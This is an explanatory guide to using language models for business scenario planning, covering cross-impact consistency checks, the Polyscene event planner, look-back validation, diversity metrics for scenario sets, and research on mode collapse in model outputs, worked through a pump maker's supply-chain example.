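In the first scenario, the Suez route scores −3 + 1 = −2 and the route round Africa scores +3 − 1 = +2, and the ships do go round Africa. High rates get +1 from the attacks and +2 from the longer route. Nothing in the matrix affects the attacks, so their states tie and either is allowed. The second scenario fails because high rates have the best total but rates in the story are low. A company that believed this story would set aside too little money for freight.

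Only two of the eight possible combinations pass, the one above and the one in which attacks are rare, ships use Suez and rates are low. The test can be very selective. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five people influence each other's opinions, and each can agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent, including one in which everybody is indifferent.

The writer can also use the totals to repair a scenario, by moving each failing driver to its best-scoring state and testing again. Here that means changing the rates to high, and the scenario then passes on the first retest. Repairing one driver often makes another fail. Weimer-Jehle's example needed five rounds, and by then a person who had disagreed at the start agreed. After the repairs, the writer should check that the scenario is still the one she wanted.

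A scenario can also fail because of a flaw in the matrix. In "Wait, then divert", ships go round Africa because the canal is closed, with no attacks. It fails in this matrix because rare attacks and high rates give Suez +3 and Africa −3. But some ships did take the Africa route during the blockage of March 2021. The experts left out a driver for whether the canal is open. When a believable scenario fails, it's worth looking for a missing driver or a wrong score before discarding it.

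### When a language model fills in the matrix

The work grows quickly with the number of drivers. With 15 drivers of three states each, the experts must fill in 1,890 cells. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, gave this job to a single language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It simulated a discussion of Germany's energy transition up to 2050 among five experts, who covered policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the wider European and global context. The instructions told the experts to argue and not to agree too quickly, but they had to settle on one answer for every item. The simulated experts chose the 15 drivers and their states, and gave each cell a score and a confidence level from 1 to 5.

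A program then simulated Germany's path 10,000 times in five-year steps. Each run varied the scores at random, with larger changes where confidence was low, and added further shocks. Finally, the model played ten stakeholders, such as industry and households, who picked one path from a shortlist of four. Ross and Ross kept more than 250,000 words of transcripts so that readers can trace each decision. This is an advantage over many human workshops, which seldom record dissent.

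A path that does well in these runs fits the model's assumptions about how the drivers affect each other. It would fit reality only if those assumptions were right, and Ross and Ross report no comparison with a human panel. Five simulated experts also don't give independent opinions, because they all come from one model with one training history. If that model wrongly treats high carbon prices as slowing investment, all five experts may well do the same.

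The 10,000 runs won't reveal a large error in the matrix if the model gave the wrong score with high confidence. Suppose the right score for some cell is −2, but the model gives +2 with the highest confidence. The program then varies the score with a standard deviation of only 0.2, plus shocks of about 0.3, so nearly every run repeats the mistake. The runs are still useful for showing how much the results depend on small errors in the matrix.

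Ross and Ross warn that a consistent scenario may still not make sense as a story, and their chosen path illustrates the risk. In the narrative, Germany turns decisively towards net zero in 2035, but strict climate policy arrives only in 2045, when a random draw introduces it. Perhaps cheaper technology explains the earlier turn, but a reviewer would want to see an argument for that, which the column totals can't provide. Reaching net zero doesn't add much to the path's plausibility either, since the stakeholders were told to prefer paths that reach it.

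The method is still attractive for a first draft because it takes days, while a conventional exercise takes months. Human experts could fill in 50 randomly chosen cells without seeing the model's answers. The share of cells where they disagree with the model about the sign would indicate how far to trust its other answers. Ross and Ross also suggest using a different model to play each expert, which might at least make the errors less alike.

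### Polyscene: criteria as rules for a chain of events

Standard cross-impact balance checks whether a set of conditions is consistent, but not how the world could reach it. Polyscene, which Abdelwahed and colleagues published in October 2026, checks the whole chain of events. It is a formal planner with no language model. An analyst writes down which events can occur, what each one requires and what it changes, and the program searches all chains up to a maximum length.

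The criteria come from Ian Wilson's list, but each becomes a rule that a computer can apply. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate them with a simplified version of Shell's exercise, set in 1972. The possible events include a war between Israel and Egypt, a US decision to resupply Israel, an embargo by the oil producers' cartel, a split in the cartel, and US economic growth. The two drivers are whether the cartel is united and whether there is war.

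| Criterion | Rule | A chain that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal consistency | A forbidden combination may not hold at any point | War, resupply, embargo, split: a divided cartel keeps up the embargo |
| Relevance | Something the organisation cares about must end up different | War, resupply: America can still buy as much oil as before |
| Challenge | The drivers must not all end as the organisation expects | No events: the cartel stays united and at peace |
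| Plausibility | Actors must have a motive, and events must connect | War, split, growth: nobody reacts to the war |
| Diversity | Each scenario must end with different driver values | The same four events as another scenario, with the first two swapped |

The first rejected chain shows why a program has to look at the whole story. The cartel is united when it imposes the embargo, and still united at the moment it splits, so each event is allowed when it occurs. The contradiction appears only afterwards. A checker who reads one step at a time could easily miss this. (The chain also breaks the plausibility rule, since nobody reacts to the split.)

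With a limit of three events, 14 chains are possible, counting the empty one, and two survive. In one, war leads to resupply and then to an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows.

The plausibility rule may be unreliable for two reasons. Abdelwahed and colleagues took it from research on programs that write stories, where events should be connected and characters should have motives. Real events don't always meet these conditions. For example, a war can coincide with a split in a cartel without either causing the other. The rule also depends on what the analyst writes down. If she forgets to say that the cartel wants an embargo, the program finds no motive for one and rejects the story closest to what happened in 1973.

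A judge could check a language model's draft against the same rules by writing the draft out as a chain of events. Someone first has to build the formal model, which needed 65 types of event for international conflicts and 17 for shipping. That is a lot of work for a single decision about motors, though the same model would be reusable next year.

### Comparing old scenarios with what happened next

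Abdelwahed and colleagues also ran the program as if it were 1 January 2021, using news and economic data from before that date. For the conflict case, they chose China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States, which form 15 pairs. The program produced eight narratives of at most five events each, and every narrative ended with a different combination of wars. Five pairs were at war in at least one narrative. Three involved Iran (against Israel, Ukraine or the United States) and two involved Russia (against Ukraine or the United States).

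By 1 January 2026, three of those five pairs had fought: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the ten pairs that the program left at peace had fought. Abdelwahed and colleagues count a war once each side has struck the other's forces or territory, so a few days of strikes are enough. Picking five pairs at random would have caught all three wars only 2.2% of the time. But the program started with news from late 2020, which already marked seven pairs as hostile or tense, and all three wars came from those seven.

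| How the pairs are picked | Chance of catching all three wars | False alarms if all three are caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five at random from all 15 | 2.2% | 2 |
| Five at random from the seven hostile or tense pairs | 29% | 2 |
| All seven hostile or tense pairs | 100% | 4 |
| All 15 pairs | 100% | 12 |

Listing all seven troubled pairs would have caught every war. The planner's rules improved on this by cutting the false alarms from four to two. But five of the seven pairs picked at random would include all three wars 29% of the time, so the result could easily be luck. The bottom row shows why coverage of later events means little unless the size of the set is also reported. The choice of countries also made the test easier, because the paper appeared after all three wars had begun and its six countries include every country that fought in them.

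The stories were less reliable than their endings. In the story leading to war between Russia and Ukraine, Ukraine asked Iran for help against Russia, although the program's own data listed Iran as hostile to Ukraine. A regional expert would have rejected that step. The story about war between Iran and the United States began with an Iranian attack, but in June 2025 the United States attacked first, following Israeli strikes on Iran. The ending may be enough for a company that only needs to know which trade routes are at risk, but a contingency plan triggered by Iranian troop movements would have failed.

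The supply-chain case had a similar problem. The program found the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but the cause in its scenario was a blocked canal, not attacks. Abdelwahed and colleagues don't count the blockage of March 2021 as a success, because they had used it to tune their definition of a closed route. The program missed only the factory stoppages, and it still missed them when the researchers raised the limit from five events to seven.

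Language models make such look-back tests much harder to trust. A model trained on text about the invasion of Ukraine will probably include an invasion when asked to write scenarios as if it were January 2021. Telling it to ignore later events doesn't remove what it has learned, so its correct predictions may come from memory. A fair test requires events from after the model's training data ends, with web search switched off. A company can also save today's scenarios with a date and a written rule for what will count as a match, then check them in two years. Either way, it should compare the model's scenarios with an equally large set from a simple method, such as listing whatever is already in the news.

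Misses can be more useful than hits, because they sometimes reveal what a model leaves out. Polyscene counts a late delivery as one event however long it is, so a factory stops only after three late deliveries and two withdrawals from its stock. But the pump maker's 20-day reserve runs out after a single delay of 22 days. The company would have to add the length of delays to such a program before using it to set its reserve.

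## Measuring how different the scenarios in a set are

If the pump maker asks a language model for twenty scenarios, it may get the same story twenty times in different words. To check, the company has to decide what counts as a difference, choose a measure that detects such differences, and know what a good set would score.

### What should differ

Scenarios can differ in wording, theme, chain of causes, end state or the response they call for. Wording says little about the rest:

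1. Ships wait six days and the factory keeps running.
2. Vessels queue for almost a week but production continues.
3. Ships wait 22 days and the factory stops running.

The first two sentences describe the same future, and the third describes a much worse one. The simplest measure, *distinct words*, divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Sentences 1 and 2 share no words, so the pair scores 18/18, or 1. Sentences 1 and 3 share seven words, so they score 11/18, or 0.61. A company that relied on this measure would keep the duplicate and discard the sentence about the stoppage. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) notes that such word counts capture only surface variation.

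If a grounded tanker and a dock strike would each delay the motors by six days, they are duplicates for a pump maker choosing its reserve, but not for someone writing a contingency plan, because their warning signs differ. For the reserve decision, the pump maker should compare the scenarios' end states, as Abdelwahed and colleagues do with their driver values, or its own responses to them (raise the reserve, lower it or leave it alone).

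### Sorting the scenarios into types

Suppose a reader sorts the model's 20 scenarios by what happens. In 14 of them, all is calm and the ships arrive on time. Two describe a six-day closure, two a 22-day closure, and two a slump in demand for pumps. That makes four types, but counting types overstates how varied the set is, because 14 of the scenarios are calm.

The *effective number* corrects for this. It is the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity as the observed mix. The calculation starts with the *Shannon entropy*, H = −Σ p ln p, where p is each type's share of the set. Here the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1:

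H = −(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 3 × 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.69 = 0.94

The effective number is e to the power H, or about 2.56. An even split, with five scenarios of each type, would give 4.

The result depends heavily on the categories. If the reader splits the calm scenarios into seven with high freight rates and seven with low ones, the effective number rises to 4.16, though the scenarios are the same. If she sorts by response instead, the short closures join the calm group, because the present reserve is enough for both. This gives a split of 16, 2 and 2, and an effective number of 1.89. The company should therefore write down the categories before anyone reads the scenarios.

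Very different mixes can also have similar effective numbers. Ten calm scenarios and ten long closures give 2.0, while 16 calm scenarios and one each of four other types give 2.18. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that 85% of language models' answers compared time to a river, yet the effective number was 1.86, close to what two equal groups would give. They therefore read the effective number together with the share of the most common type. To add variety, the company can collect more drafts and pick out the rare alternatives if some already turn up, but if the model produces only two types of scenario, more drafts may well bring more of the same.

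*Coverage* is the share of the possible outcomes in a defined space that a set includes. The pump maker's three yes-or-no drivers (canal closed, ships diverted, factory stopped) make eight combinations, and its original set of three scenarios includes three of them, or 37.5%. Combinations that can't happen should not count. If nothing except late ships can stop the factory, a stoppage with the canal open and no diversion is impossible, so coverage is three out of seven, or 43%. A more lenient measure counts individual driver values instead of combinations. The original set has full coverage by this measure because each driver is "yes" in at least one scenario and "no" in at least one.

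Coverage doesn't measure balance. The twenty scenarios include all four types, but they would still do so if 17 of them were calm. Coverage also doesn't account for anything the analyst left off the grid. If a grid covers only ships and canals, a set can fill every cell without including a slump in demand.

### Measures that use embeddings

Sorting twenty scenarios by hand takes about an hour, but sorting 5,000 would take far longer. A program can instead compute the cosine between the embeddings of every pair of texts and combine the results into one score. The table shows five such scores for two invented sets of four scenarios. Set A has two unrelated stories, each told twice, so the cosine is 1 between duplicates and 0 otherwise. Set B has four stories that partly resemble each other, with a cosine of 1/3 between any two. In the formulas, n is the number of scenarios.

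| Measure | Formula | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine | Average cosine over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Rao's quadratic entropy | Sum of (1 − cosine) over all n² ordered pairs, self-pairs included, divided by n² | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | Average of (1 − cosine) between each scenario and the one most like it | 0 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score | e to the power −Σ λ ln λ, where the λ are the eigenvalues of the table of cosines divided by n | 2.0 | 3.5 |
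| Effective rank | The same formula, with λ the eigenvalues of the embeddings' covariance, rescaled to add up to 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

The mean cosine is the same for both sets, although one has two stories and the other has four. Rao's quadratic entropy has the same weakness because it is essentially the same average expressed as a distance. When scenarios are sorted into types instead of compared by embeddings, it is the chance that two scenarios drawn at random with replacement are of different types. For the split of 14, 2, 2 and 2, that is 1 − (0.49 + 0.03), or 0.48, compared with 0.75 for an even split.

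Rao's measure is useful when scenarios come from several models, because it can be split into the variety within each model's output and the variety between models. Suppose four models write four scenarios each, and the pool of 16 has four scenarios of each of four types. The pooled score is 0.75 whether each model wrote one scenario of every type or four scenarios of a single type. In the first case, all the variety is within the models, so the company could use any one of them. In the second, it is all between the models, so the company needs all four.

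The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in *The Vendi Score* (2022), is an effective number for texts that nobody has sorted into types. It replaces the types' shares in the entropy formula with eigenvalues, which add up to 1 and each give the weight of one independent direction in which the texts vary. The score runs from 1, when all the texts are identical, to n, the number of texts, when they have nothing in common. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a set with a score of v is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples.

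An effective number based on types treats any two types as completely different, a limitation that *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) tries to remove. If the pump maker's four types had nothing in common, the Vendi score for the twenty scenarios would also be 2.56. If the short and long closures had a cosine similarity of 0.8, because both are about ships stuck at Suez, the score would fall to 2.38. Whether taking similarity into account is an improvement depends on the decision, since for the reserve, six days and 22 days are about as different as two scenarios can be.

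*Effective rank* counts the directions in which the texts spread but does not measure how far they spread. Four near-copies that differ in small, unrelated ways can score as high as four quite different stories. Schaeffer and colleagues saw this when they ranked twelve topics by the diversity of models' metaphors. Within single models, "time" was the least diverse topic by Rao's measure but the second most diverse by effective rank, because the small differences among the many river metaphors pointed in many directions.

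### How well these measures work

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on sets of 10,000 items. They varied one thing at a time: the number of groups, how evenly the items were spread over them, or how different the groups were from each other. Then they checked whether each measure put five such sets in the right order. Six measures did this reliably on artificial data, but none did on sentences from Wikipedia, where the correlation for mean pairwise distance fell to about half. Mean pairwise distance is the most commonly used of these measures, but Su and colleagues advise against it. Graph Entropy, which first links the embeddings into a network, did best on the Wikipedia sentences, with an average correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score.

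No measure responded to just one kind of difference, so a higher score could mean that a set has more types, a better balance between them or types that are further apart. Results also depended on the embedding model. Mean pairwise distance detected differences in the number and balance of types poorly with one model but reasonably well with another. An embedding built to capture writing style was no use for measuring differences in meaning.

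The test used very large sets of single sentences, while the pump maker has twenty texts of several hundred words each, so the measures may rank differently there. Sorting a set this small by hand takes little time and is probably more trustworthy. Embeddings are more useful for finding near-duplicates in a large pool, which a reader can check.

### Remove the impossible scenarios first

Impossible scenarios have to be removed before anyone measures diversity, because they are unlike the others and raise most diversity scores. If the model adds two scenarios in which container ships sail from Asia to Germany in a day, the split becomes 14, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The effective number rises from 2.56 to 3.19, even though the company can't use either new scenario.

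Climate researchers face the same problem when they summarise hundreds of scenarios that different groups wrote for different purposes. In *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles*, Beath, Smith and colleagues (2026) weight each scenario by its relevance times its quality, divided by a measure of its similarity to the others. They warn that weighting for diversity alone could favour scenarios that rely on barely realistic technologies, and might encourage people to write more of them.

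Beath and colleagues weight scenarios by diversity, which is less drastic than deleting duplicates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) once left 13 scenarios from a single group out of its emissions statistics because their emissions were virtually the same. When Beath and colleagues applied their weights to IPCC scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions moved from 2098 to 2088. They also point out that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant, since agreement between separate models is itself information.

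In a simplified version for the pump maker, each of the 14 calm scenarios would get a weight of 1/14 and each of the others 1/2. Every type then has the same total weight, and the effective number rises to 4. The share of scenarios in which the factory stops rises from 10% to 25%, but neither figure is a probability. If no scenario has the motor supplier going bankrupt, weighting can't add that possibility to the set.

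### Picking a few scenarios from a large pool

A manager will read roughly four of the twenty scenarios, and the company needs a better way to choose them than drawing at random. Four drawn at random would all be calm 21% of the time and would include one of each type only 2.3% of the time.

One approach looks for the scenarios that lie furthest apart. In *Identification of a small reliable and efficient set of consistent scenarios*, Tietje (2005) developed three ways of choosing scenarios, one of which measures distance for a whole set. Lord, Helfgott and Vervoort (2016) also proposed a method that maximises distance. In *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022) object that such methods can leave out some driver values.

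A simplified example shows how this happens. Suppose the pool has six scenarios, with delays of 0, 1, 6, 12, 21 and 22 days, and the company wants the four with the largest total distance between them. It would select 0, 1, 21 and 22, which have a total of 86 days, over a more even spread such as 0, 6, 12 and 22, which has a total of 72. The manager would see two harmless delays and two disastrous ones, and none of them would help her choose between reserves of 10,000 and 15,000 motors, since both reserves would cover a delay of one day and neither would cover 21.

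*Farthest-point sampling*, which Su and colleagues used to choose topics for their test, avoids this problem. It starts with one scenario and repeatedly adds the one furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. Starting from 0, it picks 22, then 12 (ten days from its nearest neighbour), then 6. It also picks outliers early, so a single impossible scenario left in the pool would probably be chosen.

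Seeve and Vilkkumaa aim for coverage instead. Experts rate how well each pair of driver values fits together, from −3 to +3, and the average over all pairs in a scenario is its consistency. A program keeps the most consistent scenarios and finds the smallest group of them that includes every listed driver value. If several groups are equally small, it chooses the one whose least consistent scenario has the highest consistency.

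A Finnish electricity company provides an example. Three of its drivers are the type of competitors (four values), the rate at which customers leave (three) and the pace of digitalisation (three), which allow 36 combinations. Together, the six most consistent combinations include every value. At least four scenarios are needed to include every value, because one driver has four, and the program finds four that do, each with a consistency of 2.33. It leaves out the most consistent combination, which scores 3. A group containing that combination would have had a higher average (2.42), but two of its members would have scored only 2.

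Covering every value is a sensible default, but it gives trivial drivers as much weight as important ones. Carlsen, Lempert and colleagues (2016), in *Choosing small sets of policy-relevant scenarios by combining vulnerability and diversity approaches*, also look for scenarios that expose a proposed policy's weaknesses. In at least one of the pump maker's four scenarios, the present warehouse should end up empty. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* warns against sets in which every scenario stays close to business as usual, and sets that mix cautious and extreme scenarios arbitrarily.

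*Scenario search* (Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues, 2025) used a simple simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated to compare an optimising program with three older methods, including clustering and the two-by-two matrix of drivers. As expected, the program's sets were more diverse, plausible and comprehensive, since it was built to produce those qualities.

### What to compare a score with

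Judging whether a mean cosine of 0.75 is high requires a *reference distribution*, the scores to expect without the effect in question. If the company suspects that a model repeats itself, it needs to know how similar scenarios on the same subject are when they don't repeat each other.

The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined a well-known claim that language models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. The original researchers had treated a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a sign of convergence, using as their baseline pairs of answers to different requests, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. But any two answers to the same request share a subject and usually a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity was 0.72 when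 they identified these pairs by clustering the embeddings and 0.70 when they had a language model label the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. Some convergence remained after this correction, but much less than the first comparison had suggested.

Cosine similarity was also only a modest guide to whether two answers shared an idea. When one pair of answers shared an idea and another pair didn't, it scored the first pair higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

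The same caution applies to other embedding scores. Four scenarios with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between every pair have a Vendi score of only 2.2. Judging by those medians, they could be four different stories about one shipping route, in which case a judge who expected a score near 4 would wrongly reject the set. Set size also matters, because the Vendi score can't exceed the number of scenarios, and some other measures are sums that grow as scenarios are added. The company should only compare sets of equal size, with texts of similar length.

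The best reference is a group of sets that people wrote to the same brief. Suppose ten teams of planners each write four scenarios about the reserve, and their mean cosines range from 0.66 to 0.78. A model's set at 0.75 would not be unusual. A set at 0.86 would be more repetitive than all the human sets, but this is weak evidence that the model tends to be more repetitive than people. If the model were no different from the teams, its set would still have a one in eleven chance of being the most repetitive. Several sets from the model would provide stronger evidence.

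Scenario sets written without AI are getting hard to find. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online participants but dropped it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers. To get a human baseline, a company can have its planners write scenarios in a supervised room or use sets from before chatbots existed. Published sets are a rougher comparison because they were written to different briefs. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) measured six major sets and found that they were relatively diverse, but that there may be a trade-off between covering more possible futures and avoiding redundant scenarios.

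## How much language models repeat themselves, and what reduces it

*Mode collapse* is a language model's tendency to give its few most typical answers far more often than the alternatives. *Homogeneity* is the similarity of outputs across repeated runs, users or models. Hardly anyone disputes that both occur, but researchers disagree about how severe they are and whether a better prompt is enough to deal with them.

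### The Artificial Hivemind study

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) started the current argument about how much language models repeat themselves. The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot and picked 100 for their main test, including one for a short description of iPhone cases. They tested more than 70 models and described 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers averaged the cosine similarity between every pair of the 50 answers.

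That average was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, while random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Switching models did not help much. When two different models answered the same request, their answers had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen, a Chinese model, wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about wealth and self-help.

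Jiang and colleagues then tried *min-p sampling*, which discards any token that is far less likely than the most likely one and so allows a higher temperature. Even so, 61.2% of pairs scored above 0.8. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because users shouldn't need to search for the right settings. They also plan to test other sampling methods and training that rewards a model for exploring several good answers.

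### What the reanalysis changed

Schaeffer and colleagues used the original answers from 43 of the models, but replaced the baseline of unrelated requests with pairs of answers that shared a request but not an idea. Even these pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them pass the 0.8 threshold.

The effect is much smaller when the baseline is pairs with different ideas. Only about one pair in 2,000 passes 0.8 when the requests are unrelated, so a rate of 61.2% is more than a thousand times that baseline. It is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. That is still a real excess, and it may be an underestimate, because the different-idea pairs also came from models and any writing style that models share would raise the baseline.

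The study's most striking example was less well supported by the data. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of the 2,150 answers they shared, 90% used the river but only 3% used weaving, and dozens of other images appeared a few times each. However, many of the rare images came from models that listed several metaphors instead of choosing one, so extra drafts won't necessarily produce alternatives with every model.

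Another of the original measures is hard to interpret as evidence either way. For each request, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar answers and found that they came from about eight models on average. The figure would be one if the most similar answers always came from a single model, and about 22 if similarity didn't depend on which model wrote an answer. Nobody has worked out what 25 properly diverse writers would score.

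Schaeffer and colleagues also reject the conclusion about training. The failure of one sampling method is little evidence about other methods or prompts, and the original study did not test any change in training. Min-p was also a poor choice for the test, because the human ratings its inventors collected show no gain in diversity.

Jiang and colleagues showed that a model gives very similar answers when it receives the same open-ended request repeatedly. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this with 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.805. Neither team has shown that models repeat themselves more than people do. A group of people might well compare time to a river too, as Heraclitus did.

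### A small comparison with people

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) collected human answers for *NoveltyBench*. They counted two answers as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, which is close to what a manager wants from a scenario set. A story with the same plot and new character names doesn't count as different. They labelled 1,000 pairs by hand and trained a classifier to apply this rule. The main text reports that it matched human labels on 79% of test pairs, but an appendix gives 71%.

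Twenty models answered each of 1,100 requests ten times. On average, GPT-4o gave 2.9 different answers out of ten, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 1.8. Smaller models often gave more varied answers. The version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) averaged 5.2, while the version with 405 billion averaged 3.2. These models are now old, but the results are a reason not to assume that a more capable model will give more varied answers.

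Models that gave more varied answers were not always more useful. The researchers also calculated a utility score, which gives no credit for a repeated answer, scores each new one for quality, and gives later answers less weight because the user may have stopped reading. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of different answers, 6.7 out of 10, but scored only 2.8 out of 10 for utility. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, gave 5.7 different answers and scored 4.6.

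As a human baseline, eight of the researchers answered 100 of the requests, and as a group they were more varied than most of the models. They all worked or studied at one institution, which probably made their answers more alike, but they also knew what the benchmark was for, which may have made their answers more varied. The comparison is also between eight people and one model asked eight times. A single person asked eight times for the best car would keep naming the same one. The result is therefore much more relevant to a company that replaces a workshop of eight planners with eight runs of a model than to one that replaces a single planner.

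### Better stories, but more alike

Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that stories written with help from generative AI were rated higher individually but resembled each other more. Padmakumar and He reported in the same year that writing with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, made the content of essays less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites both findings, but in its own experiments, training on example answers left some models less varied than the examples and others more varied, depending on the model and the data.

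A model can improve each planner's scenario and still make the collection less varied. Suppose ten planners each write one scenario for the pump maker. Working alone, they produce ten different stories of mixed quality. With a model's help, every story improves, but six of them are now about a grounded tanker, so management has five different futures to consider instead of ten.

### Why training narrows the output

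One proposed cause is that the people who rate answers during post-training prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They tested for it with pairs of answers to the same request, using 6,874 pairs from a public set of ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same correctness score, but raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a *base model*, one without post-training, gave its wording a higher probability.

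The researchers treat a rating as the answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, where zero would mean no bias. Post-training then pushes the model towards highly rated answers, with a penalty for moving away from its original probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best the model can do is:

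new probability ∝ (original probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and only the power γ matters. Suppose a canal closes, and the base model again gives probabilities of 0.6 to a grounding, 0.3 to a missile and 0.1 to a strike as the cause. With α and β both at 0.5, γ is 2 and the grounding rises to 78%, as it did when the temperature was halved. If the penalty β is only 0.1, γ is 6 and the grounding rises to 98%. A slight preference among raters can nearly eliminate the alternatives, even though nobody thinks they are worse.

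This is mathematically the same as lowering the temperature to 1/γ, so raising the temperature should undo it. But a higher temperature would also flatten the differences between good and bad answers, and Jiang and colleagues note that high temperatures tend to produce incoherent text.

It is less clear how much of the narrowing this bias explains. Familiar wording may be easier to use, in which case α includes some true quality that the correctness score missed. Also, when Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured the diversity of poems (one minus the average cosine) at successive stages of training for Tulu 3, an open model, about 70% of the loss came before any training on raters' preferences. Diversity was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and 10.8% after training on preferences.

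*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compared two models that went through the same three stages. The model trained to reason at length lost most of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning, while the ordinary assistant lost most during preference training. The loss seems to depend on the training data rather than on any one stage. In the reasoning model's stories, a score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while diversity of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so judging by wording alone would have suggested that diversity was increasing.

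Chat formatting may also contribute to repetition. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that models give less varied answers to open-ended requests when the prompt includes the hidden markers that show who is speaking, even at high sampling temperatures.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests where every option should have been equally likely. More than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases, the gap between two options' scores exceeded 14 on a logarithmic scale, making the favourite over a million times as likely as its rival. Doubling the temperature would still leave it about 1,100 times as likely. Asking a model to "pick a cause at random" is therefore a bad way to vary scenarios, and a spreadsheet's random-number function would pick the cause properly.

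### Comparing the remedies

The tests below used different tasks and measures, so the sizes of the effects can't be ranked against each other.

| Remedy | Test | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Poet persona | Metaphors, 15 models (Schaeffer and colleagues) | Rao's quadratic entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.44 in the pooled answers; the rise in ideas was not significant |
| System prompt asking for novelty, or paraphrased requests | 100 varied requests, 3 models (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues) | Slight gain |
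| Several answers at once | Stories, difference rated by people from 1 to 4 (Zhang, Yu and colleagues) | 2.74 to 2.76 |
| Several answers with probabilities | The same stories test | 2.74 to 3.06 |
| Showing the model its earlier answers | The same 100 requests and 3 models | Roughly matched eight people |
| Mixing 15 models | Metaphors (calculated from Schaeffer and colleagues' figures) | Rao's entropy rose from 0.19 within one model to 0.34 in the pool |
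| One combination of drivers per draft | No comparable measurement | Unknown |

### Rewording and personas

Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about…" on 12 topics, all fixed in advance. One added the word "creative". Another told the model to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. The most effective one gave the model the persona of a poet known for startling imagery and raised the effective rank of the pooled answers from 44 to 120.

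The near-tripling in that figure may overstate how many new ideas the poet added. When a language model labelled the main idea in a sample of answers, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which was not statistically significant. The instruction to avoid the typical answer gave 3.97. Much of the apparent gain may have been the same ideas in fancier words, which would not help a company choosing a reserve.

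Rewording may still add ideas that this result missed, because the count included an idea only if at least ten of the 100 sampled answers shared it. Five new ideas with four answers each would have gone into the unclassified pile, which grew from 20% of the answers to between 39% and 45%. Among the classified answers, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 34%, which suggests somewhat less repetition. Schaeffer and colleagues didn't check whether quality held up. For scenarios, it would be sensible to have a person read the unclassified drafts before deciding that a persona works.

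### Asking for several answers

In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks the model for several answers, such as five, and a probability for each. Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that a request for one story has a single most typical answer, whereas the most typical answer to a request for a range of stories is a varied set. For the same number of answers, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by embeddings, as asking for one answer at a time. On Tulu 3 after preference training, it raised diversity from 10.8% to about 30%, two-thirds of the base model's level.

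Simply asking for several jokes raised the human rating from 1.83 to 2.93, and also asking for probabilities raised it only to 3.01. For stories, asking for several answers without probabilities barely raised the rating. Scenarios are more like stories, so the probabilities are probably worth including. The raters judged only 90 pairs for each kind of writing, on ten topics, so small differences are not very reliable.

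The prompt can also ask for answers with a probability below some limit, such as 0.10, and lower limits gave more diverse results. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality slightly, especially in the smaller models. Very long lists lowered it further, so the researchers asked for only five answers per request for creative writing.

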